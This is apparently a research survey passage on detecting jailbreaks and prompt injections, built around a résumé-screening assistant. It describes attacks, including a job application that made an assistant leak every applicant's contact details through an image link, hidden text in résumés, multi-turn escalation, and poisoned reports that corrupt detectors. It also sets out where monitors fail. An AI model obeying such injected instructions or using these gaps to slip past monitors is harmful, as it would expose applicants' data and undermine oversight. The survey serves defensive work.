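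For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests what a prompt does. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, attaches the jailbreak to other requests that the model is known to refuse, and checks whether the model now answers them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks. This was worse than the retrained detector, but the monitor found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed. At that false alarm rate, it is better suited to alerting an analyst than to labelling training data. A similar monitor for the hiring assistant could insert a suspicious passage into an ordinary résumé and check whether the score or the assistant's actions change. It would catch a hidden instruction but also react to any honest sentence that makes an applicant look better.

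Another approach is anomaly detection. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of known safe and known unsafe prompts. If it is far from both, the system treats the prompt as a new jailbreak and retrains on it. In Yang, Fu and colleagues' own tests, it detected 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues tested it on six threats from Sangfor's live traffic. It flagged only 20–60% of the examples of four threats as unfamiliar, and none of the examples of the other two, which were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. Ming and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, but the result fits the usual weakness of anomaly detection, which is that it misses attacks that resemble ordinary text.

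Sangfor therefore relies mostly on its staff to collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. It also computes a novelty score, which measures how far a conversation's meaning is from the ten most similar training examples, but it alerts staff only when at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster. This rule filters out random oddities, but it also filters out any attack that someone uses only a few times.

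In its 2025 report, Anthropic says it pays $1,500 to $26,000 to people who report a universal jailbreak. It also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. In 2026 it announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The company forecasts that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

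Anthropic also argues that a malicious user is unlikely to remain the only person who knows a powerful jailbreak for long, because many other people are looking for one and can earn a reward for reporting it. This argument depends on the reward being worth more than a private sale, and the company says it will keep checking whether this is true. The argument is much weaker for a hiring product that pays no rewards and that few researchers test.

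### When one success is too many

Rapid response suits attacks that do a little harm each time. If an attack makes a hiring assistant score weak applicants too highly, an employer who learns of it after the tenth case can still protect thousands of later decisions. But if an attack makes the assistant send every candidate's file to a thief in a single email, retraining the detector afterwards protects only other employers.

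Peng and colleagues make the same distinction for dangerous knowledge, and warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single harmful answer could do great damage. Anthropic's case for its safeguards depends on the assumption that a novice building a weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so blocking a jailbreak within days would interrupt the project. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little guidance is enough, and that it is somewhat uncertain whether a novice could get a usable plan in one short session and carry it out without further help.

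For harms of this kind, the developer has to prepare a defence in advance, either by training a detector on anticipated attacks or by limiting what the assistant can do. The hiring assistant's ability to send attachments is a good one to limit.

### False reports that corrupt the detector

Attackers can influence the training of a system that learns from reported attacks. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) planted reports that passed as genuine jailbreaks but corrupted the variants that a language model generated from them. In a training set of 6,000 examples, 18 planted reports were enough to corrupt 1% of the data, because each report produced about three examples.

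In some tests, the corrupted detector flagged up to 100% of harmless prompts of a kind the attacker chose, such as those in a certain format. In others, it missed up to 96% of harmful requests that had a feature the attacker chose. Generating more variants from each report could make the problem worse. In the main *Rapid Response* experiment, about 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 training examples came from a single example, so one planted report could have affected about 8% of the data.

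Targeted damage is hard to notice in the overall false alarm rate. When Huang and colleagues targeted particular academic subjects, the detector flagged an average of 78% of harmless questions on the chosen subject, including 98% for professional law, and 5% on others. If something similar happened to the hiring assistant's detector and lawyers sent in 1% of the résumés, the overall false alarm rate would rise by only about one percentage point, while nearly every lawyer's résumé would trigger an alarm. The developer could discover this by running the new detector in shadow mode, as Cisco does, and comparing false alarms by occupation, and could then undo the damage by rolling back the detector.

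Systems that update without human review are probably the most exposed to poisoning. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that updates its knowledge of attacks every week or month from published papers and datasets. It uses a dataset's popularity as a sign of quality, but a popular dataset can still contain planted examples. Sangfor keeps a person in the loop, partly to make poisoning harder. But the planted reports in *Rapid Poison* worked as jailbreaks, so a reviewer who only confirmed that a report was genuine would have accepted them. The reviewer would also need to check the examples that the language model generated from each report.

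Huang and colleagues tested two automatic defences. The first, a language model that screened incoming reports, missed about 10% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The second, generating the variants with a model hardened against prompt injection, worked better and cut false alarms on the law questions from 98% to zero. But the planted reports used fixed templates, and the researchers expect that attackers who adapted them to the hardened model would do better.

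## What a detector reads, and a design for one application

More training examples help a detector only if it can read something that differs between attacks and ordinary text. For hidden skill lists, that means the page as well as the words. Detectors can use six kinds of signal, and each requires the defender to anticipate something different:

| Signal | What the defender must anticipate | What survives a change of wording | Access and delay |
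|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one input | How attackers write in this kind of document | Little, apart from signs of hiding in the file | The input alone; a fraction of a second for a small classifier |
| Source and expected role of the text | What each source normally contains | An order to the assistant is out of place in a résumé | The user's request and a label for each source; a little more computing |
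| Whole conversation | How attackers spread a request over several turns | The direction of the conversation | The stored history; works only once enough turns have passed |
| Internal activations | Harmful requests or sample injections, for one particular model | Possibly the model's internal reaction | The model's internals; can often act before the answer starts |
| Output | Forbidden content | The content the attacker wants | The answer, which the application must hold back or interrupt |
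| Proposed tool calls | Forbidden actions | The action, the recipient and the data sent | Control of the software that runs the tools; from almost no delay to a second run of the model |

### The text of one input

Hull and Capitella, in *Domain-specific prompt injection detection*, describe early work on job applications at the security company WithSecure. Their recruiting assistant, built on GPT-4 Turbo (now an old model), read all the applications for a job in one prompt and picked the best. They then wrote a job application that made the assistant add an image to its answer. The image's web address contained every applicant's contact details, so the recruiter's browser sent them to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without the assistant having to call a tool.

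To catch such applications, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on real CVs, injections from a public collection, and CVs with injections inserted. The scores they published after each of ten passes through the training data are consistent with a test set of 40 attacks and 40 benign texts. After the first pass, the detector caught 32 attacks and raised one false alarm. After the second it caught 34 and raised 13, and after the tenth it caught 31 and raised five. Because the test set is small and the results vary so much between passes, the detector's true detection and false alarm rates are very uncertain.

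In informal tests, the detector caught injections in several languages, although its training data was in English. It also flagged the sentence "This is a test", probably because most training texts that weren't CVs were attacks, so the detector partly learned to recognise CVs. It would probably flag many harmless emails from candidates too.

This kind of classifier is fast. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds per résumé for PromptGuard. But its performance depends heavily on whether the defender anticipated the right attack strategies. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) found that filters trained only on plainly inserted instructions did poorly against injections written as if the original task were already finished.

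Signs of concealment survive rewording much better. Barach tested a detector that looks for concealed text and disguised characters as well as typical phrases. The test used 72 synthetic résumés with injections, half of them reworded to avoid the detector's phrase rules. The detector caught all 64 that used concealment and missed four of the eight with visible injections. An applicant can avoid the concealment checks by leaving the text visible, but a recruiter may then read it. Barach wrote both the attacks and the detector, so the perfect score on concealed text probably overstates how well the detector would work on real files.

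### The source and expected role of the text

Because the same order can be legitimate from a recruiter and an attack in a résumé, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, score each sentence of a document in the context of the user's request. Let *q* be the user's request, *s* the document, *s*₋ⱼ the document without sentence *j*, and *φ* a model that turns text into an embedding. For each sentence, the detector reads two vectors:

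*φ*(*s*ⱼ) and *φ*(*q*, *s*) − *φ*(*q*, *s*₋ⱼ).

The first represents the sentence alone, and the second represents how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the request and document. A sentence listing another programming language should change the meaning of a programmer's résumé very little, while an order to forward files should change it more. The software deletes the sentences that the detector flags and passes on the rest, so a false alarm removes one sentence from an applicant's résumé instead of discarding the whole résumé.

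Liu and colleagues report that this method beat existing detectors on usefulness, security or both in simulated agent tasks. It needs no access to the guarded model, but for a résumé of 60 sentences it must compute 61 embeddings of nearly the whole text and 60 of single sentences.

*CommandSans* (2025) works on even smaller pieces, labeling each token by whether it belongs to an instruction meant for an AI and removing those that do. It can therefore remove an order to a recruiter's email assistant without removing a candidate's request that the recruiter return a form. *PARSE* (2026) suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that a tagger like this might wrongly flag the language of authority in some professions, such as the legal "shall".

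Knowing the source doesn't help with a hidden skill list, because skills are exactly what a résumé should contain.

### The whole conversation

Some jailbreaks spread a harmful request over many turns, each of which looks harmless alone. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at the security company Zscaler to catch these attacks.

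The obvious method is to read the conversation as one long text, but the cost of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of the length. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, this takes about 38 million comparisons in each layer of the network. The Zscaler detector instead works in two stages:

1. A small language model reads each turn separately and produces one vector that summarises the turn and one for each token. This takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer.
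2. A second network compares the summaries in order, so it can notice, for example, that the user has returned to a request the assistant refused earlier. It can also look back at particular words in any turn.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. They anticipated eight strategies, including gradual escalation, splitting a harmful task into innocent questions, and rephrasing a request after each refusal. Some of the benign conversations also grow longer and more detailed, as an escalating attack does, so that the detector would not treat every probing conversation as an attack.

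On 14,038 other conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a classifier, caught 78.3% with a false alarm rate of 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the second network with an average of the turn summaries, detection fell to 75.6% and false alarms rose to 4.6%. This is good evidence that the relations between turns carry information that the separate turns lack.

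The comparison with Claude is less informative, because the smaller detector had learned from thousands of examples labelled in a similar way to the test. The researchers removed test conversations that overlapped with the training data, but the two sets still share several attack strategies, including gradual escalation and the sudden insertion of a harmful turn. The 92.1% therefore mostly measures how well the detector catches new examples of anticipated strategies. The detector also keeps only the most recent 24 turns and 256 tokens of each, while test conversations had up to 102 turns. Most résumés are longer than 256 tokens, so the detector would need changes before it could read a whole one as part of a conversation.

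### The model's internal activations

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) needs no examples of jailbreaks at all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, start from the observation that a jailbreak tends to resemble a harmful request in some of the model's layers and a harmless one in later layers. MTK looks for this movement:

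1. The developer runs 800 benign and 800 openly harmful requests through the model and records the activations at each layer.
2. For a new prompt, the software sorts these 1,600 references at each layer by their distance from the prompt. It notes the positions of the ten nearest benign references and averages them.
3. The averages from all the layers form the prompt's "trajectory". An anomaly detector, trained only on the trajectories of benign prompts, flags unusual ones.

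In a simpler version with one neighbour, a prompt would get a 5 at a layer where its four nearest references are harmful and the fifth is benign. An ordinary prompt would get close to 1 at nearly every layer. The defender has to anticipate the requests people will make, but not how they will disguise them.

The researchers tested ten kinds of jailbreak on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen jailbreak scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign prompt 94% of the time. On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of one kind of automated jailbreak at a false alarm rate of 5%. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods. That rate may be higher on other prompts of this type, because a quarter of the benign references came from the same benchmark and were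 of the same type. When attackers who knew the method optimised their prompts against it, MTK still caught 76% of those prompts on Llama-2-7B.

Other activation-based methods do need labelled jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on them to find the layers where jailbreaks look most distinctive, then made the model skip those layers. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks on a model without safety training and left its behaviour intact on 94% of benign prompts.

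Defenders can also anticipate an attack's effect on the model without writing any attack text. *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) starts with the activations of a model that is refusing a harmful request. It finds directions that move those activations towards compliance, which simulates a successful jailbreak without knowledge of any attack strategy. It then trains a correction that pushes such activations back towards refusal. With the correction, attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak. The method steers the model rather than detecting attacks, so these results don't show how well a detector trained on the same simulated activations would perform.

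For prompt injection, the choice of internal signal determines which attacks a detector catches. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared five signals on two open models from 2026, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs for each model. These are the AUROC scores of two of them:

| Signal | Model | Attacks that the model obeyed | Attacks that it did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: has the model's attention moved away from the user's instruction? | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
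| | Gemma-4-26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield: do the activations resemble those for known injections? | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker would be better for blocking attacks that are about to succeed, and PIShield for finding out who has attempted an attack. Both can act before the model answers. PIShield's overall score was 0.935 on Gemma but 0.793 on Qwen, so a developer who changes the model needs to test the detector again. A company that uses a model through an ordinary API usually can't use either detector, because it has no access to the model's internals.

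### The output and the proposed tool calls

A detector that reads the output can look for what the attacker wants, as Constitutional Classifiers do for weapons information. For injections, one useful sign is a response that performs tasks the user didn't request, which *AgentWatcher* (2026) tells its detector to treat as a possible injection. An unrequested image in a ranking would count, but an inflated score would not, because the recruiter asked for a score.

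Tool calls are easier to check than prose because the action, recipient and data are in separate fields. The developer can check each call the model proposes before it runs, without access to the model's weights, as *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out. *ClawGuard* (2026), for example, replaces secrets such as access keys before a call sends them anywhere.

Checking a call when the model proposes it is too late to prevent some harms, because injected text may already have changed the model's plan or answer. *LivePI* (2026) therefore also screens the prompt. Its second check uses the first detector's result to help decide whether to allow each call, block it or send it to a person.

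*AttriGuard* (2026) instead tests whether outside text caused the call. It repeats the step with any commands in that text weakened, and blocks calls that the model no longer proposes. If the recruiter asks the assistant to invite Ana, and her résumé contains an order to forward other candidates' files, the model should still propose the invitation in the second run, but not the forwarding. The method needs no list of attack strategies, but it requires running the model again. It would probably miss an invitation that resulted from a hidden skill list, because the list contains no command to weaken.

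### A design for the hiring assistant: attackers and limits

The design below assumes a rented model, which rules out detectors that read activations. It has to deal with both dishonest applicants and thieves who want other candidates' details. The hireEZ data is strong evidence that dishonest applicants exist. Hull and Capitella showed that the theft can work, but there is little evidence of how often anyone tries it, so planning for it is a judgement based on the harm it would do.

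Leaving out a conversation-level detector is also a judgement, made because only recruiters can chat with this assistant and their employer knows who they are. A company that lets applicants chat with the assistant should add that detector.

Attacks can arrive through résumés, emails, attachments and portfolio pages. Data can leave through emails and through the answer on the recruiter's screen. Ordinary software can rule out several bad outcomes without having to recognise an attack:

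| Forbidden outcome | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text changes a score | The model receives only text that is visible on the page | Evidence that hidden text is the usual method |
| One applicant's résumé exposes another's details | The model scores each résumé in a separate session | Logic: a model cannot reveal what it has not read |
| The answer sends data to an outside server | The screen shows plain text, with no images or live links | Evidence from the WithSecure demonstration |
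| An email goes to a stranger | The assistant can write only to the address on the application form | Judgement |
| An email carries other people's files | The assistant cannot attach files | Judgement |

Recruiters will also want to compare candidates, which requires the model to read several résumés together. The assistant should do this in a session that cannot send email. This recommendation is also a judgement, and it adds a step for the recruiter.

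### Training examples

The developer should keep hidden skill lists out of the text classifier's training data, because the classifier would learn from them to flag qualified applicants. The developer should instead use the lists to test the detectors that examine the page, hiding the text by colour, size, position and layering. Zhang and colleagues list all four methods as available to applicants.

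The text classifier needs examples of instructions. Six goals, eight framings and four places to put the text give 192 combinations, and 20 examples of each give 3,840 attacks. These numbers are judgement calls. Including attacks that combine framings has better support, since about 60% of the hidden instructions in the hireEZ data used more than one technique.

Liu and colleagues' way of generating training data is worth copying. They used separate calls to a language model to write the clean document, the user's request and the attacker's goal, then inserted the attack at a random point between sentences. This prevents the classifier from relying on a fixed position or a fixed pairing of document and attack. They also added paraphrased attacks and varied the proportion of these in the training data to balance usefulness against security. The best proportion differed between types of task,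 so the developer has to find it by testing on hiring documents.

The benign examples should include texts that are likely to cause false alarms:

- Real résumés from security engineers who describe prompt injection. Evidence from other detectors suggests that imitations are a poor substitute.
- Files with watermark fragments, decorative text and unusual headers, which caused many of the false alarms at hireEZ.
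- Short emails and cover letters, because of the WithSecure detector's mistake with text that was not a CV.
- Résumés from lawyers and managers that use the language of command. This rests only on the hypothesis in *PARSE*.
- Emails that ask the recruiter to do something, such as confirm a date. This is a judgement.

### Where each detector goes

When a résumé arrives, the first detector checks the file for hidden text. Zhang and colleagues developed two ways of doing this. One, which needs less computation, looks for tiny letters, text that nearly matches its background, and text that barely shows when the page is rendered. A language model then reads only the suspicious passages and judges whether they are attempts at manipulation. The other gives an image of the page and the text extracted from the file to a model that can read both, and asks it to identify any extracted text that doesn't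 appear on the page.

| | Cheaper detector | Dearer detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Share of flags that were correct (estimate) | 86.1% | 92.7% |

Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés. Based on the researchers' manual checks, the cheaper one found about 683 cases of manipulation, and the more expensive one found 41 that the cheaper one had missed. Running the more expensive detector on every résumé would have cost about $830, or $20 for each extra case. This design runs it only on résumés that the cheaper detector flags and on those close to the cut-off for an interview. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near such cut-offs, where a small manipulation can decide who gets through. Spending the money on these résumés is still a judgement, and an employer with few applicants could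 easily afford to run the more expensive detector on all of them.

Neither detector's detection rate is known. The researchers examined 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but a sample of 100 can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed résumés. That would be roughly 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors found.

Next, the text classifier reads the visible text of each résumé, email and portfolio page, with a label for the source, before the assistant's model does. This placement is reasonable because the assistant can give a wrong score without making a tool call that could be checked. The classifier's likely accuracy is unknown because the closest published test, WithSecure's, used only about 80 examples.

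The last detector checks each outgoing email for details about anyone other than the recipient. Separate sessions should make such details rare, so this detector mainly protects against mistakes in the rest of the design.

### What happens after a flag

If the first detector finds hidden text, the assistant scores the visible résumé as usual and shows the hidden passage to the recruiter. At hireEZ's rates, 10,000 résumés would produce about 128 flags, of which about 18 would be harmless. A recruiter can check that many, while automatic rejection would wrongly turn away those 18 applicants. Barach also recommends human review, and notes that unusual formatting often depends on the tools and templates an applicant has access to.

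If the text classifier flags a visible passage, the recruiter reads the document before the assistant does. Deleting the passage would be quicker but could remove a real qualification. Sending the document to the recruiter first is a judgement call, and it becomes impractical if the classifier raises many false alarms.

If the email detector raises a flag, the application holds the message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a person approving a high-impact action see the action, its target and details, the evidence behind it, and its likely side effects. For an email, the person should see the recipient, the full text, and the document that prompted it.

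The application should also record every passage it removes, because a recruiter who never sees a deleted sentence won't know to report a mistake. *Beyond Pattern Matching* warns that false alarms can make an agent less useful without anyone noticing.

### Retraining

The developer keeps every confirmed attack and false alarm as a test case and runs them all whenever the model, its instructions, the tools or the text-extraction software changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this kind of continuous testing because any of these changes can weaken a defence. For example, a change in how the software extracts text from PDFs could let hidden text through even if the detectors stay the same.

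Every three months, people also examine 300 randomly chosen résumés that no detector flagged. If they find no attacks, the share of unflagged résumés that contain one is probably below 1%. The interval and sample size are judgements, and a large employer could examine more résumés. When reviewers find a new attack strategy, the developer generates variants of it along with harmless documents in the same style, and a person checks both before training.

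The mix of attacks may need to change as well. Instructions made up 9.5% of the hidden injections in hireEZ's more recent collection and 4.3% in the one that goes back to 2019. The collections come from different sources, so the difference may not be a trend. If the share rises within the employer's own applications, the text classifier will matter more, and the developer should spend more on examples for it.

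## Measuring performance on unseen attacks and false alarms

The developer has to test the hiring assistant's text classifier before relying on it, but the most common kind of test, a random split, gives scores that are too high. The developer shuffles all the labelled examples, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Nearly every strategy, template and source in the test set then also appears in the training set, so the score mostly reflects how well the detector recognises examples like those it was trained on.

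### Why a random split overstates performance

In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) got nearly perfect scores on a random fifth of a dataset that mixed attacks from a prompt-hacking contest with benign passages from Wikipedia. A random forest, a fairly simple method, labelled 99.5% of the test examples correctly using only word frequencies. But the task was easy because contest entries addressed to a chatbot look nothing like encyclopedia sentences. The score is little evidence that the classifier could find an injection inside an ordinary document.

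*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* compares the same classifier trained under two splits of synthetic prompts. With a random split, accuracy was 100% in every run, but about 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The second split kept three types of attack out of the training set: encoded instructions, instructions cut into pieces for the model to reassemble, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66% for a rule that labels every prompt an attack. The classifier still caught 88% of the instructions in pieces, but only 18% of the encoded ones.

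A developer can remove the most obvious clues by keeping near-copies of an example together in either the training set or the test set. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a detector for LLM agents, splits its data so that the two sets share no task templates, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the task instead of the attack. Such a split still leaves the same attack strategies in both sets.

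### Four stricter splits

| Left out of training | Clues the detector loses | Clues it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| One attack strategy | That strategy's usual phrases and structure | Related strategies, and the same writers and sources |
| One generator (the person or model that wrote the attacks) | The writer's style | The same strategies and kinds of document |
| One source (a whole dataset) | Its formatting, its topics and its mix of attacks and benign text | Strategies that other datasets also contain |
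| Everything after a date | Attacks and document styles that appeared later | Old attacks that people still use |

The later splits usually change more at once, but they are not always harder. For example, a new dataset may contain only familiar strategies.

### Leaving out one jailbreak type at a time

Hawkins and colleagues, in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, used the first of these splits. They combined 1,483 jailbreaks with 13,735 ordinary prompts and fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to tell them apart. In 30 runs with random splits, it missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks. They then removed one type of jailbreak from the training data at a time and tested the classifier on that type:

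| Type left out | Examples labelled by hand | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | 112 | 4% |
| Asking it to act as a superior model | 38 | 0% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 22 | 0% |
| Asking it to simulate a jailbroken model | 34 | 4% |
| Appealing to ethics | 10 | 8% |

Some of the attack types overlap, so these excellent results may overstate how well the classifier detects unseen attacks. The three types in the middle all belong to a family that the researchers call privilege escalation, so when one is left out, the training data still contains two similar types. Ethical appeals have no similar type in the training data, and the classifier missed more of them than of any other type.

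The researchers labelled a few hundred jailbreaks by hand, but many of the labels came from classifiers with an accuracy a little above 80%. Some mislabelled role-play prompts therefore probably stayed in the training data during the role-play test. The ethical-appeal result can't come from the ten hand-labelled prompts alone, because one miss among ten prompts would be 10%. The researchers also enlarged their data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. If a random split put versions of the same prompt in both the training and test data, the 1.7% for known types is too low.

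The prompts are in English and date from the early years of ChatGPT. Words such as "OpenAI", "guidelines" and "jailbreak" are common in prompts of every type, so a classifier could catch a new type by these words alone. An instruction hidden in a résumé would contain none of them. The researchers don't report a false alarm rate, but their accuracy and detection rate on known types imply a rate of about 1.6%.

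The experiment is decent evidence that a classifier can recognise a new variety of early ChatGPT jailbreak, but weak evidence about attacks that change how the text looks. In the same kind of test, the detector in the DeBERTa experiment missed 82% of encoded attacks, so the choice of which attacks to leave out of training can affect the result more than the choice of detector.

### New writers, new sources and later dates

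The second split matters most to a developer who generates anticipated attacks with one language model, because the detector may learn that model's style. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested MTK, the detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers, on persuasion attacks written by three models using the same method. With Llama-2 as the guarded model, MTK caught 14 of 19 attacks by GPT-3.5, 30 of 44 by GPT-4 and 9 of 37 by Llama-2. Llama-2's attacks were also the hardest to catch on the three other guarded models. The samples are small, and MTK doesn't train on jailbreaks, so this is not a true held-out test. But it suggests that a detection rate for one model's attacks may not apply to another's, even when both use the same strategy.

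Testing a detector on held-out attacks from the same generator as its training data does not show how well it catches attacks from other sources. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined the published training data of PIGuard, a detector trained partly on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. At a false alarm rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA's attacks, and 95.1% of the half that was missing from its training data. It caught 2.1% of the injections from AgentDojo, which other people wrote for a different kind of document.

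In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. With ordinary random splits, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912, and on smaller models it fell as low as 0.829. Some datasets contained only attacks and others only benign text, so a classifier could score well by recognising the dataset. Another classifier, trained to identify which dataset a text came from, was right 96.6% of the time.

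False alarms also rose. The classifier flagged under 1% of the business emails in one collection when it had trained on other emails from that collection, and about 17% when it had not. The two test samples differed, so the comparison is approximate. The hiring assistant also reads email, so a detector trained only on résumés could have the same problem.

A split by date comes closest to real use because everything can change at once. Piet and colleagues found that a fixed detector gradually got worse on jailbreaks from 2023, but these were probably an easy case. The researchers simulated part of the stream of attacks by sampling jailbreaks from a website in proportion to users' votes, so popular old ones could keep appearing, and they left out attacks optimised by software. A developer should therefore report results separately for later attacks that have no earlier counterpart.

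The cut-off date also has to apply to the training data of any language model involved, since that data may describe later attacks. Liu dealt with this by using a detector model whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised AgentDojo's injections. It caught 55% of them at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### When one input in ten thousand is an attack

Suppose an application receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks:

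| | 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 65% detection, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 | 65 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 35 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 6.1% |

If *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

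When attacks are this rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. The first setting catches 30 more attacks than the second but raises 9,000 more false alarms, or 300 for each extra attack. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 168 hours at the first setting and about 18 at the second. At 95% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real.

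Hidden text is much more common in résumés. If 100 of 10,000 résumés contained attacks, a detector with the first pair of rates would raise 95 true alarms and 99 false ones. But the text classifier is meant to detect instructions, which made up less than a tenth of the hidden passages at hireEZ. If only ten of the 10,000 résumés contained attacks, it would raise nine or ten true alarms and about 100 false ones.

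A false alarm rate also depends on the text used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged 12–27%, depending on the guarded model. Resetting the threshold using real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%. With Llama-2 as the guarded model, this cut average detection across twelve jailbreak families from 96.5% to 57%. At a target of 1% false alarms, detection was 12.5%.

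### PromptShield and later detectors

Both pairs of rates in the table are rounded results from the PromptShield detector of Jacob and colleagues. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 65.3% of attacks, while the best earlier detector, PromptGuard, caught 9.4%. Part of the gain came from its size, since a version with 184 million parameters, built on the same base model as several of the earlier detectors, caught 31.5%. More training data also helped, as the large version caught only 28% when trained on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000.

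PromptShield's training data combined chatbot questions, instruction-following tasks, injections made from those tasks, and entries from a hacking contest. Many of the attacks in both the training and test data used the same four strategies: adding a command, telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, pretending that the first task is finished, and combining these. PromptShield was trained on all four, but the earlier detectors were not retrained on the same data, so the comparison favours PromptShield. The test had about 24,000 examples, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means at most about 24 false alarms.

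The same results show why AUROC is a poor way to choose a detector. PromptGuard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard, 0.874 against 0.765, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it caught 12.8% of attacks, while InjecGuard caught 20.4%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In one of Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of jailbreaks, but it caught only 11% of them at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

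Newer detectors do better on some kinds of text. Liu tested fifteen of them, though not PromptShield, on BIPIA and on the output of tools in two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. These are four of the results:

| Detector | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
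| PromptGuard 2 (large version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |

All detection rates are measured at a 1% false alarm rate. The thresholds were chosen on the test data, which favors the detectors. The environments contain too few benign outputs to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A detector's rank on BIPIA was almost unrelated to its rank on AgentDojo.

The form of the training examples seems to explain much of this. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool outputs with injections planted in them, and Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in the five training datasets he searched. PIGuard's training data contained most of the attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those it hadn't, so having seen the exact words did not help when the surrounding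 text was different. This is a good reason for developers to place the attacks they anticipate inside whole résumés and emails instead of training on the attack text alone.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Some harmless texts use the same words as attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1.) The researchers tried every threshold on detectors from several training runs, but none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of these prompts. The lowest false alarm rates they could reach at that F1 averaged between 23% and 28%. They chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary traffic would be lower.

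Professional language can have the same effect. A simple word-frequency classifier in the same study flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, which somewhat supports the suspicion that a detector might flag lawyers' résumés.

Other false alarms have no obvious cause. One of AgentDojo's tools returns a short message confirming that it has updated a password, and PIGuard gave this message the highest possible score for an injection. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Because an agent often reads several outputs for one task, these flags would have interrupted 59.8% of tasks. Detectors with many false alarms in one agent environment tended to have many in the other, but false alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict the rates in these environments.

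Training on anticipated attacks can make all this worse, as the DeBERTa experiment shows. Adding just 24 examples of encoded and split attacks raised accuracy on those types and ordinary benign prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. The researcher then made new encoded prompts, half of them malicious and half harmless:

| | Before the 24 examples | After |
|---|---|---|
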